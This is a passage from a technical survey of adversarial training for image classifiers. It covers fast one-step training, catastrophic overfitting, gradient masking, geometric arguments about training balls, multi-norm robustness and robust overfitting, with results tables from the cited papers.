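Once PGD training worked, researchers tried to reduce the computation it required. "Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, computes the gradients for the weights and the perturbation in the same backward pass. It repeats each batch of images several times in a row so that the perturbation can build up, and makes proportionally fewer passes through the data.

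Wong and colleagues returned to a single FGSM step, but started it from a random point in the ball. They also shortened training by using lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255. The first two rows come from the original papers, which used other networks and weaker test attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Time |
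|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, seven steps, original | 87.3% | 45.8% | 83 hours |
| Free, original | 86.0% | 46.3% | 13 hours |
| PGD, seven steps, faster setup | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |
| Free, faster setup | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 minutes |
| One step from a random start, faster setup | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |

In Wong and colleagues' results table, PGD training scored 4.6 percentage points higher than one-step training when both used the same speed-ups, which does not quite support their conclusion that the two are equally effective. Most of the time saved also came from those speed-ups, which cut PGD training time by a factor of about 72. To reach 45% robust accuracy, one-step training took 6 minutes and PGD training took 17.

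On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, one-step training took 12 hours and reached 43.4% accuracy under PGD, while free training took 52 hours and reached 43.3%.

### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can fail suddenly. Accuracy under PGD drops to zero, even on the training images, while the model still withstands the one-step attack. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting, and in their CIFAR-10 runs, small changes in the attack determined whether it happened.

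| Starting point of the step | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

Mądry and colleagues had seen the same failure in 2017. Their larger FGSM-trained network correctly classified 90.3% of clean images, 95.1% of FGSM-perturbed images and 0.0% of images perturbed with seven-step PGD. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the higher accuracy on FGSM-perturbed images than on clean ones suggests that the network was using the perturbation as a clue to the label. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) similarly compares the training perturbation to the trigger in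 a backdoor attack, a pattern that makes a model give a particular answer.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, traced the collapse to the shape of the loss. They measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient at each image and the gradient at a random point in its ball. A cosine of 1 means the gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. Around the 23rd pass through CIFAR-10, the average cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. The loss had curved so sharply inside the ball that the slope at the image no longer led to the worst points, as in the one-pixel example.

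A single part of a network can cause this. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a one-layer network with four filters, small patterns of weights that the network applies across the image. One filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplified small pixel changes. Setting that filter's weights to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help because training examples need to span the entire ball around an image, while plain FGSM produces only points at the ball's corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving the results of ten-step PGD to the corners before training on them. The model reached 50.6% accuracy under attack, against 50.5% for normal PGD training, so training on corners alone was enough when they came from ten-step PGD.

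They attribute the benefit of random starts to shorter perturbations, for which a linear approximation is more accurate. FGSM from the original image with a step of 7/255 did almost as well as the random start, at 45.4% against 45.6%. Random starts extended the workable radius on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under attack was zero. They can also fail when training runs longer. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start only delayed the collapse from the 20th pass through the data to the 70th.

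### Repairs, and how well they hold up

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's repair, GradAlign, penalizes the model when the gradients at the image and at a random nearby point have different directions. It prevented the collapse even at ε = 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a simpler repair, which switches to PGD for a few batches whenever the collapse begins. The model lost and regained its robustness several times but ended up robust. Other methods, reviewed in *SORA* (2026), adapt the step size during training.

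*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared over twenty low-compute methods on the same networks and training schedule, without extra data. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 for some of them, averaged over three runs. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are harder datasets with 100 and 200 classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
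| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 minutes |
| LIET, one step | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 minutes |
| NuAT, one step | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 49 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 minutes |
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 33 minutes |

The benchmark keeps each run's most robust version, measured on separate validation images, so plain FGSM does not score zero here. LIET, which removes information about the label from the attack's starting point, matches multi-step training with well under half the computation. NuAT, which penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and perturbed images, does equally well on CIFAR-10 but much worse on the other datasets. A fix that works on CIFAR-10 may not work on other datasets.

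Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of an FGSM-trained network every few dozen batches to track how its robustness collapsed. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell sharply within 75 batches, about a fifth of one pass through the data. Over 100 batches spanning the collapse, it dropped from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The only early warning came 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, when the directions of the one-step and multi-step attacks began to diverge.

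Pan then moved the network's weights gradually from an average of recent weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but the network lost about 70% of its robustness. The one-step loss is almost the same for robust and collapsed networks, so it would not push the weights back.

Pan's repair resets the weights to their running average when validation accuracy under PGD drops by more than eight percentage points. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none of four collapsed with them. With resets, average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.5%, equal to that of multi-step training, and training took about half the time. The method is sensitive to when the reset happens. In one run, a threshold of ten points delayed the reset by one pass through the data, and final accuracy was 7.9% instead of 50.6%. Pan notes that four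 successful runs cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 53%. The method also does not work for plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually lose their robustness too.

### How many attack steps are enough?

Multi-step training can also collapse if it takes too few steps for the size of the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that two-step PGD training collapsed, though only at larger radii than FGSM training did. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at the small radii of 2/255 and 4/255, although d is 49 times as large as on CIFAR-10. Collapse depends on how much the loss bends within the ball, and a larger d does not necessarily make it bend more.

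More steps can help a lot when the training attack is weak. *TAET* (2025) studies data in which some classes have far fewer examples than others. Increasing the training attack from five steps to ten raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 19.8% to 31.2%, but it lowered clean accuracy from 78.9% to 74.3% and lengthened each pass through the data from 54 seconds to 85. Robustness to several attacks peaked at 30 steps, when a pass took 208 seconds.

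Testing a robust model also takes more attack steps. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) records the step at which each image first fails during a 20-step attack with ε = 0.1. On an ordinarily trained model, most images failed after the first step. On a model adversarially trained at the same radius, some failed early and others failed only after many steps. If the attack had stopped after a few steps, those later images would have been counted as robust.

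### Gradient masking

A model can also make gradient attacks fail without becoming more robust. In this case, called gradient masking, the gradient becomes zero, erratic or misleading, so an attack that follows it misses adversarial examples that still exist. If this happens during training, the loss on attacked examples falls and training appears to be working. A test that uses a similar attack will also overestimate the model's robustness.

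Rounding alone can make the gradient steps fail. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, the slopes of the loss with respect to the two class scores are p − 1 for the correct class and 1 − p for the other, where p is the probability of the correct class. If the computer rounds the probabilities to exactly 1 and 0, both slopes are zero. Backpropagation then returns zero for every pixel, and since the sign of zero is zero, PGD never moves from its starting point. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports this problem in networks that classify marks on ballot papers, and shows that a different loss function lets the attack work again.

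Catastrophic overfitting ends in gradient masking too. After the collapse in Pan's experiment, the model had 86% accuracy under a three-step PGD attack, but the ten-step attack broke almost every image. Even fifty steps can be too few. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, training with a method called SSAT gave 51.5% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 38.3% under AutoAttack. The gap between the two attacks was only 3.7 percentage points for multi-step training with averaged weights.

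According to Wong and colleagues, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's 2018 paper on obfuscated gradients was among the first to defeat many published defences. Such attacks can replace an uninformative gradient with one from a smoother model that imitates the defence. *Keep It Real* (2025) applies this approach to defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One such defence, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used Hyperprior's own gradients, but failed against attacks that used substitute gradients or none. Another compression defence, designed to produce more realistic images, kept most of its accuracy under all of these attacks, so its robustness did not come only from masking its gradients.

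Designing an attack for a particular defence has usually required an expert. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do it. One agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. An agent using a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. These results date from March 2025, and AI agents have become much better at programming since.

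## What lies outside the balls used in training?

Even if adversarial training made the model right at every point of every training ball, an attacker could still perturb new photographs. The model would therefore also have to be right in the rest of the tube that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe, which is the region within ε of the data manifold.

### How little of the tube the balls fill

Let k be the dimension of the manifold, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe a position on it. For a curved sheet of paper in a room, k = 2 and d = 3. The tube always has the full dimension d, because an attacker can also leave the manifold in d − k perpendicular directions. The number d − k is called the codimension.

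Khoury and Hadfield-Menell bound the share of the tube that n training balls can fill, using the ℓ2 norm and an ε small enough that the tube does not run into itself. The balls together have at most n times the volume of one d-dimensional ball. The tube has at least the volume obtained by placing a perpendicular ball of dimension d − k and radius ε at every point of the manifold. Dividing the two gives

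$$\frac{\text{volume of balls}}{\text{volume of tube}} \;\le\; \frac{b(d)}{b(d-k)}\cdot\frac{n\,\varepsilon^{k}}{V} \;\approx\; \left(\frac{2\pi}{d-k}\right)^{k/2}\frac{n\,\varepsilon^{k}}{V}$$

where V is the k-dimensional volume of the manifold and b(m) is the volume of an m-dimensional ball of radius 1, which for even m is π^(m/2)/(m/2)!. With n fixed, the bound goes to zero as the codimension grows.

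Almost all of a high-dimensional tube's volume lies near its outer edge. If d − k = 3,062, half of the volume is more than 0.9997ε from the manifold. By Pythagoras, a training ball at that distance from the manifold reaches only about 0.02ε sideways from the point directly above its centre, so it misses nearly all of the tube's volume above the neighbouring parts of the manifold.

Their flat example has no curvature to complicate matters. The manifold is a k-dimensional cube, and the training examples form a grid on it, spaced so that every point of the cube is within ε of an example. The balls therefore cover the manifold completely. The side of the cube and the radius cancel, which leaves

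$$\text{share of tube} \;\le\; \frac{b(d)}{b(d-k)}\cdot\left(\frac{k}{4}\right)^{k/2}$$

For k = 10 and d = 3,072, the ratio of the two ball volumes is 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ and the last factor is about 98, so the balls fill at most about 3.5 × 10⁻¹² of the tube's volume. The table varies d and keeps k at 10, only an illustrative value.

| Input dimension d | Largest share of the tube inside the balls |
|---|---|
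| 20 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 784 (MNIST) | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 3.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ |

No finite training set can cover the whole tube of points within ε of the data manifold if the balls around the training examples also have radius ε. When the manifold is flat, a point exactly ε above it is within ε of only one point on the manifold, so a ball covers it only if that one point is a training example.

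In the flat example, however, increasing the training radius by about 41% is enough to cover the entire tube with the same grid, whatever d is. Every point of the tube is at most ε above the manifold and at most ε sideways from a grid point, so it lies within √2·ε of a training example. The share in the table is tiny mainly because volume grows so quickly with radius in high dimensions, not because the uncovered points are far from the balls.

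The larger radius is usable only if no other class lies within it. The grid must still cover the manifold, and for a ten-dimensional cube with sides ten times ε, that grid has about 10¹² points.

### Why nearest neighbour can need fewer examples

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives every point in input space the label of the closest training example, however far away that example is. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare it with an idealised form of adversarial training, a learner that correctly labels every point inside the training balls but may assign any label outside them.

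The comparison uses two parallel flat manifolds, one per class, a distance of 2 apart. The best boundary runs halfway between them, at distance 1 from each, so the learner may use training balls of radius 1. Both methods must correctly classify every point within ε of the manifolds, where ε is less than 1.

Let η be the farthest that any point on a manifold can be from its nearest training example. The hardest point in the tube is then ε above the manifold and η sideways from the nearest example, at a distance of √(ε² + η²). The ball-based learner needs this to be at most 1. Nearest neighbour needs only that no example of the other class is closer, and those are at least 2 − ε away. Solving for η gives

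$$\eta_{\text{ball}} \le \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \eta_{\text{neighbour}} \le 2\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$$

The number of examples needed to cover a k-dimensional manifold grows as η⁻ᵏ, so the ball-based learner needs more examples by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon}}\right)^{k} \;\ge\; 2^{k/2}$$

The factor is at least 32 for k = 10 and about 10¹⁵ for k = 100. The follow-up paper states the result only up to a constant factor, which suits the volume argument better. The gap depends on k alone. Once the training balls are wider than the tube, d no longer affects how many examples either method needs.

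### Experiments with circles and planes

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell then varied the codimension while keeping the data simple. For one dataset, they placed two concentric circles, with radii of 1 and 3, in spaces of increasing dimension. Networks trained in the ordinary way became steadily less robust as the dimension grew, even though a thousand training points on each circle covered it densely.

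They also measured the direction of perturbations found by the fast gradient sign method. With one perpendicular direction, 88% of perturbations were within 10 degrees of it, compared with 11% expected for random directions. With 500 perpendicular directions, 93% were within 10 degrees of the perpendicular space. The second figure is not evidence that the method finds such perturbations more often than chance would, because more than 99.9% of random directions would also be that close.

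One adversarial training experiment used two square planes, 2 apart, with 450 training points on a grid. The test points sat at the centres of the grid squares, as far as possible from the training points and exactly on the edges of the training balls. A small network trained with PGD at an ℓ2 radius of 1 still had adversarial examples at distances below 1, and they became easier to find as the codimension rose. A nearest neighbour classifier made no errors.

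These results fit the theory less well than they appear to. At codimension 500, the balls fill at most 0.6% of the tube, yet the network's accuracy under attack, averaged over the tested radii, was 87%, so it had clearly learned something about the space between the balls.

Denser data also helped less than it would have with perfect training. With 6,498 examples, every point on the planes was within 0.25 of an example. If the network had classified every point in its training balls correctly, it would have been correct at distances up to about 0.97 from the planes in any dimension, except near the planes' edges. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, report only a small improvement from the denser data at high codimension. Many of the remaining failures were therefore probably inside the balls, where the search or the training had fallen short.

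Their comparison on MNIST is harder to interpret. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, nearest neighbour classified 78% of perturbed digits correctly and the Mądry model classified none, but the attack had targeted the Mądry model. A separate attack designed for nearest neighbour fooled it and left the Mądry model unaffected. A radius of 0.5 also lets an attacker turn any digit into the same uniformly grey image, so no classifier could be truly robust on much more than a tenth of the digits.

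### Replacing the balls with Voronoi cells

The follow-up paper keeps adversarial training but changes the region that the attack may search. The Voronoi cell of a training example x contains every point that is closer to x than to any other training example. Together the cells fill all of input space, so they leave nothing between them. When the examples are dense, the cells are long in the directions perpendicular to the manifold, which is where balls cover least. The objective becomes

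$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x'\in \mathrm{Vor}(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

There is no radius to choose. An example near another class gets a small region, and an isolated one gets a large region.

In practice, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell ignore neighbours of the same class, since the attack need not avoid points that should have the same label. They look up the ten nearest examples in each of the other classes. The attack takes gradient steps from x and stops when the next step would land closer to one of those examples than to x.

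On the two planes at codimension 500, Voronoi training raised average accuracy under attack from 87% to 92%. On MNIST, the Voronoi model matched the Mądry model up to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, the radius used to train the latter. At 0.4, the Voronoi model had 76.3% accuracy and the Mądry model had 2.6%. Much of that difference comes from the larger training region, because retraining the Mądry model with ordinary balls of radius 0.4 raised its average accuracy from 67% to 76%, which closed more than half of the gap to the Voronoi model's 81%. On CIFAR-10, the Voronoi and Mądry models tied at 29%, though the Voronoi model did better against large perturbations and worse on clean images.

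The tests used only the fast gradient sign method and an iterated version of it, with no gradient-free attack, so the MNIST gain may be smaller than it looks. The cells are also of limited practical use on photographs, where the nearest example in pixel space is often of the wrong class, so the cells assign the wrong labels to some regions.

### Nearest neighbour and adversarial training on photographs

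Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, compared the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier with adversarial training on real images. They made 45 two-class tasks from each of CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. For adversarial training they used TRADES, which lowers the loss on the clean image and also penalises any difference between the model's outputs on the clean and perturbed versions.

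A nearest-neighbour classifier labels x correctly when the closest example of the right class is nearer to x than the closest example of any other class. Let m be the difference between these two distances. A perturbation of length t can increase the first distance by at most t and reduce the second by at most t, so the label stays correct for every t below m/2. A training image is at distance zero from itself, so its guaranteed radius is half the distance to the nearest training image of another class.

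The table gives average accuracies on the CIFAR-10 tasks. TRADES trained against the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, with settings tuned for each task.

| Test | Nearest neighbour | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Clean test images | 75.1% | 92.7% |
| ℓ∞ attack of 8/255, training images | 100% | 74.6% |
| ℓ∞ attack of 8/255, test images | 58.8% | 73.4% |
| ℓ2 attack of 1.74, training images | 100% | 29.3% |
| ℓ2 attack of 1.74, test images | 53.0% | 27.9% |

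Nearest neighbour is perfect around the training images but much worse around new ones. Around new images, TRADES beats it on the perturbations that TRADES trained against, but nearest neighbour beats TRADES under the ℓ2 attack. In a second experiment, nearest neighbour also beat almost all of 69 robust models from the public leaderboard under the ℓ2 attack. Some of those models had trained on millions of extra images.

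Hagai and Weiss describe the ℓ2 perturbations as only slightly different from those used in training. They checked that the pictures still looked the same, but geometrically the difference is large. The radius of 1.74 is the distance from the centre of the ℓ∞ box to its corners, so the ℓ2 ball contains the whole box and has about 10⁹⁶⁶ times its volume. This radius is also three and a half times the one researchers normally use for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10. The MNIST comparison is even less informative, because its ℓ2 radius of 8.4 is nearly as large as the ℓ2 norm of a typical digit image.

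They do not recommend nearest neighbour on raw pixels because its clean accuracy is poor. They suggest applying it to better features, such as those a network computes. The guarantee would then apply to distances between features, and extending it to pixels would require a limit on how fast the features can change as the pixels change.

### Does the uncovered volume matter?

The tube theorem is correct about volumes, but concluding from it that adversarial training fails also requires assuming that the model is unreliable everywhere outside the training balls. The same measurements are evidence against this assumption. TRADES was right on 92.7% of clean test images and nearest neighbour on 75.1%, so for at least 17% of test images TRADES was right although the closest training image had the wrong label. Its accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack was only 1.2 percentage points lower on test images than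 on training images. Other models show a much larger drop, but a model that behaved arbitrarily outside its training balls could not come close to TRADES's result.

In the two-plane example, one flat boundary halfway between the planes classifies every point of both tubes correctly, for any k and d. A learner restricted to linear rules would find a boundary close to it from a modest number of examples, even if the balls around those examples filled a trillionth of the tube. The 2^(k/2) gap applies to a learner with no guarantee outside its balls, as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell say when they introduce it.

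Volume is also a poor measure of risk, for the same reason that random noise is a poor test. Errors that fill only a billionth of the tube could still lie next to every photograph. How much of the tube the training balls cover therefore does not show whether a model is safe or vulnerable.

The theorem does show that correctness inside the balls does not prove correctness between them. Any such proof needs an assumption about the model or a great deal of data. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) calculate how much data is enough without assuming anything about the model. Their classifier can be any set of points and need not come from a neural network. They study how far its boundary can lie from that of the Bayes classifier, which makes the fewest errors on clean data.

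With unlimited data, the two boundaries differ by at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and by a constant times √ε if it has corners. The constant typically grows only polynomially with d. With n samples, the same guarantees hold with high probability if n is at least of the order of

$$n \gtrsim \varepsilon^{-Cd}, \qquad \tfrac{3}{2} < C < 3$$

At d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, even C = 3/2 gives about 10⁶⁹²⁸ samples, ignoring constants. In this analysis, high dimension causes little difficulty with unlimited data but a severe problem with limited data, because samples must land in every tiny ball of the region.

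Morris and colleagues show that the condition is sufficient, but not that it is necessary. They expect that the true requirement may be closer to ε⁻ᵈ, which is still about 10⁴⁶¹⁹. They also assume that the data fill a region of full dimension d rather than a thin manifold. For both reasons, the count does not estimate how many examples a network needs for photographs. But CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the count does show how heavily a network must depend on its own structure and the structure of the data.

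### The best boundary depends on the norm

Even a model that correctly classifies every point in the tube for one norm can fail on perturbations of a different shape. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell cite tests in which the Mądry MNIST model, trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, kept 35% accuracy under ℓ2 attack and 0% against an attacker who could change a few pixels by any amount. They disagree with researchers who had called this overfitting to ℓ∞. They argue that the model did what it was trained to do, and that the best boundary for either ℓ∞ or ℓ2 is a poor boundary for the other.

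Their example has two classes on concentric spheres with radii r₁ and r₂. In ℓ2, the boundary farthest from both classes is the sphere halfway between them. To find a point on the ℓ∞ boundary, place a cube with sides of length 2Δ on top of the inner sphere's north pole, and enlarge it until its upper corners touch the outer sphere. The centre of the cube is then at ℓ∞ distance Δ from both classes. Each upper corner has d − 1 coordinates of size Δ and one of r₁ + 2Δ, so

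$$(d-1)\Delta^2+(r_1+2\Delta)^2=r_2^2$$

and Δ shrinks like 1/√d. With radii of 1 and 3 and d = 3,072, Δ is about 0.05. The centre of the cube is directly above the pole, so its ℓ2 distance from the inner sphere is also 0.05. The halfway sphere is at distance 1 everywhere. A model that learned the ℓ∞ boundary would give up about 95% of the ℓ2 distance it could have had at that point.

The halfway sphere is the best boundary in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's own measure, so this example does not prove their conclusion that in general no single boundary can be optimally robust in all norms. They define a boundary's robustness as its smallest distance from the data. Along the diagonal, where all coordinates are equal, the spheres are only 2/√d apart in ℓ∞, so no boundary can do better than 1/√d, or 0.018, which the halfway sphere achieves exactly. The example shows that training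 for ℓ∞ alone can produce a boundary that is needlessly weak in ℓ2, but not that training for both norms would require sacrificing robustness in either.

### Perturbations that no classifier can resist together

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove an unavoidable conflict in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. In their data, each point has a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x₀, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d further features is a normal variable with standard deviation 1 and a small mean of y·a/√d. Each of these d features is only weakly correlated with y, but if a = 3, the sign of their sum matches y 99.9% of the time.

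An ℓ∞ attacker with radius 2a/√d can take an input with y = +1 and lower every weak feature by 2a/√d, leaving x₀ unchanged. The weak features then have the means of class −1. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, so an ℓ1 attacker with radius 2 can take an input with y = −1 and reverse the sign of x₀, which is a change of exactly 2.

Both attackers produce inputs with the same distribution, in which x₀ is +1 with probability p and the weak features have mean −a/√d. The correct labels are opposite, so any classifier's error rates in the two cases add up to at least 1. The same holds with the classes exchanged. Even with more data and a perfect search, every classifier is wrong at least half the time on average over the two attacks, no better than one that always gives the same answer.

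A rule that uses only x₀ resists the ℓ∞ attack as well as p allows, and a rule that uses only the sum resists the ℓ1 attack, so each attack can be resisted alone. Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar, slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ perturbations combined with small rotations and shifts. They also caution that distributions this simple need not resemble real data. The proof shows that a conflict can exist, but measuring its size for images requires experiments.

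### Training against several kinds of perturbation

One remedy is to run an attack for each kind of perturbation at every training step. Tramèr and Boneh tried training on all the resulting examples and, separately, on only the one with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10 they used an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, half the usual size, and an ℓ1 radius of 2000/255, or about 7.8. The last column gives union accuracy, the share of images on which no attack of either kind succeeded.

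| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| All examples | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Worst example only | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

If one model could match each specialist, and the specialists failed on the same images, union accuracy would be 66.2%. The best result is about five points lower, so the conflict on CIFAR-10 is much milder than in the artificial example. Results for ℓ∞ combined with rotations and shifts were similar, with 65.7% union accuracy against a possible 71.0%. The specialists' union accuracy there was only 8.7% and 0.0%.

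Results were worse on MNIST, although it is the easier dataset. Separate models reached 91.1% under ℓ∞, 78.5% under ℓ1 and 71.8% under ℓ2 attacks, but the best single model had a union accuracy of only 52.4%. Gradient masking explains part of this. Most pixels in a digit image are black, and networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks learn to ignore any pixel below a threshold of about ε. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can push a few pixels past the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero and so doesn't indicate that this would help. Training therefore appears to succeed against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks until the model is tested with attacks that don't use gradients, which expose the failure.

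Training on several sets of perturbations still leaves out combinations of them. An attacker might combine half of the allowed rotation with half of the allowed pixel change, which lies in neither original set. Against such mixtures, the accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 model for ℓ∞ and rotations fell from 65.7% to 56.0%, and that of the corresponding MNIST model from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 lowered accuracy less on CIFAR-10, from 61.1% to 58.0%. It would not lower the accuracy of a linear classifier, because a linear classifier that resists two norm balls separately also resists every such mixture of them.

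The compute needed for training grows in proportion to the number of attacks. This is manageable for three norms, but the list of changes a person would overlook has no obvious end.

### Multi-norm tests in 2026

Recent work has tried to avoid the compromise by using different model weights for different inputs. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) start with one model trained against ℓ1 attacks and another trained against ℓ∞ attacks. They connect the two with a curve through weight space and train the curve so that the models along it resist ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Models near each end are best against the type of attack used to train that end, while models in between are best against ℓ2 attacks. For some layers, the final network keeps versions from several points on the curve, and a small router chooses which version of each layer to use for a given input.

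On CIFAR-100, this raised union accuracy over the three norms to 18.23%, compared with 15.86% and 15.21% for two earlier methods. The gain is worthwhile, but more than four in five images still fail under at least one norm. The router also adds a weakness, because an attacker can try to steer an input to the version that handles it worst. Zhang and Wang therefore exclude models that are too weak under any one norm, even if they are excellent under another.

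Most models on the public leaderboard were trained against a single norm. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) tested ten of the leaderboard's ℓ∞ models for CIFAR-10 under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Their accuracy was 12.3 percentage points lower averaged over the three norms than under ℓ∞ attacks alone, and 23.5 points lower in the worst norm. ℓ1 attacks reduced accuracy the most. These figures are rough, because the paper's abstract gives 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case accuracy, while its results section gives 11.2 points for that gap.

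Any such figure also depends on the radii, and no rule determines which ℓ1 radius corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Talluri cites an earlier benchmark by Dai and colleagues, with nine attacks at twenty strengths each, in which the tested models' worst-case accuracy was below that of random guessing. Accuracy can fall that low because an attacker can choose a perturbation after seeing how the model responds. If the range of strengths is wide enough, some perturbations would also change what a person sees, and a model's failure on those would not count against it.

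## How far have more data and compute helped?

Early adversarially trained models for CIFAR-10 withstood attacks on their training images but often failed on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network with PGD until it classified almost every training image correctly under attack. Its accuracy under attack was about 50 percentage points lower on test images, at 47%. Its clean test accuracy was about 87%, so most of the drop was specific to attacked images. On MNIST, the same approach reached around 90% accuracy on attacked test digits, only slightly below its accuracy on attacked training digits.

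### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked this gap during training. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues for 200 epochs, or passes through the data. They divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten after 100 epochs and again after 150. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while accuracy on attacked training images kept rising. Clean test accuracy was slightly higher at the end than at the peak (86.6% against 86.1%), so monitoring it would not have revealed the decline.

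The same thing happened on every dataset they tried. The table gives robust accuracy on test images under PGD.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Highest during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet result is the least certain, because Rice and colleagues continued training an existing model and its accuracy fluctuated widely. Robust overfitting shows up only on images outside the training set, unlike the catastrophic overfitting of one-step training, which a stronger attack reveals on the training images themselves.

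The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the best point in training. Choosing that point using the test images would inflate the measured accuracy, so Rice and colleagues also tried choosing it using 1,000 images held out from the training set. On a smaller network, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 53.3% they got using the test set.

Early stopping improved plain PGD training enough to cast doubt on several years of apparent progress. TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6%, which researchers considered a substantial improvement over PGD training. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached 57.7% on the same architecture under the same attack.

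When training ran to the end, penalizing large weights, masking part of each image and blending pairs of images all did worse than early stopping. Larger networks were more robust at the peak and at the end of training, but their accuracy still declined in between. Only extra data clearly improved on early stopping. Adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier raised the best robust accuracy to 59.8%.

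### Why robustness can need more examples

Schmidt and colleagues suspected that CIFAR-10 was too small to train a standard network robustly. They proved that such a shortage can occur in a simple model with two classes. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

$$x = y\mu + \sigma z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d)$$

where z is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers. The vector μ is unknown and has length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. The noise σ may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). At d = 3,072, d^(1/4) is about 7.4, so one coordinate may reveal very little about the label, although all of them together reveal a great deal.

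A single example x with label y is enough for ordinary classification. The learner uses w = yx as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights are mostly noise, but on a new input the errors from thousands of coordinates largely cancel, and with high probability the classifier is wrong at most 1% of the time.

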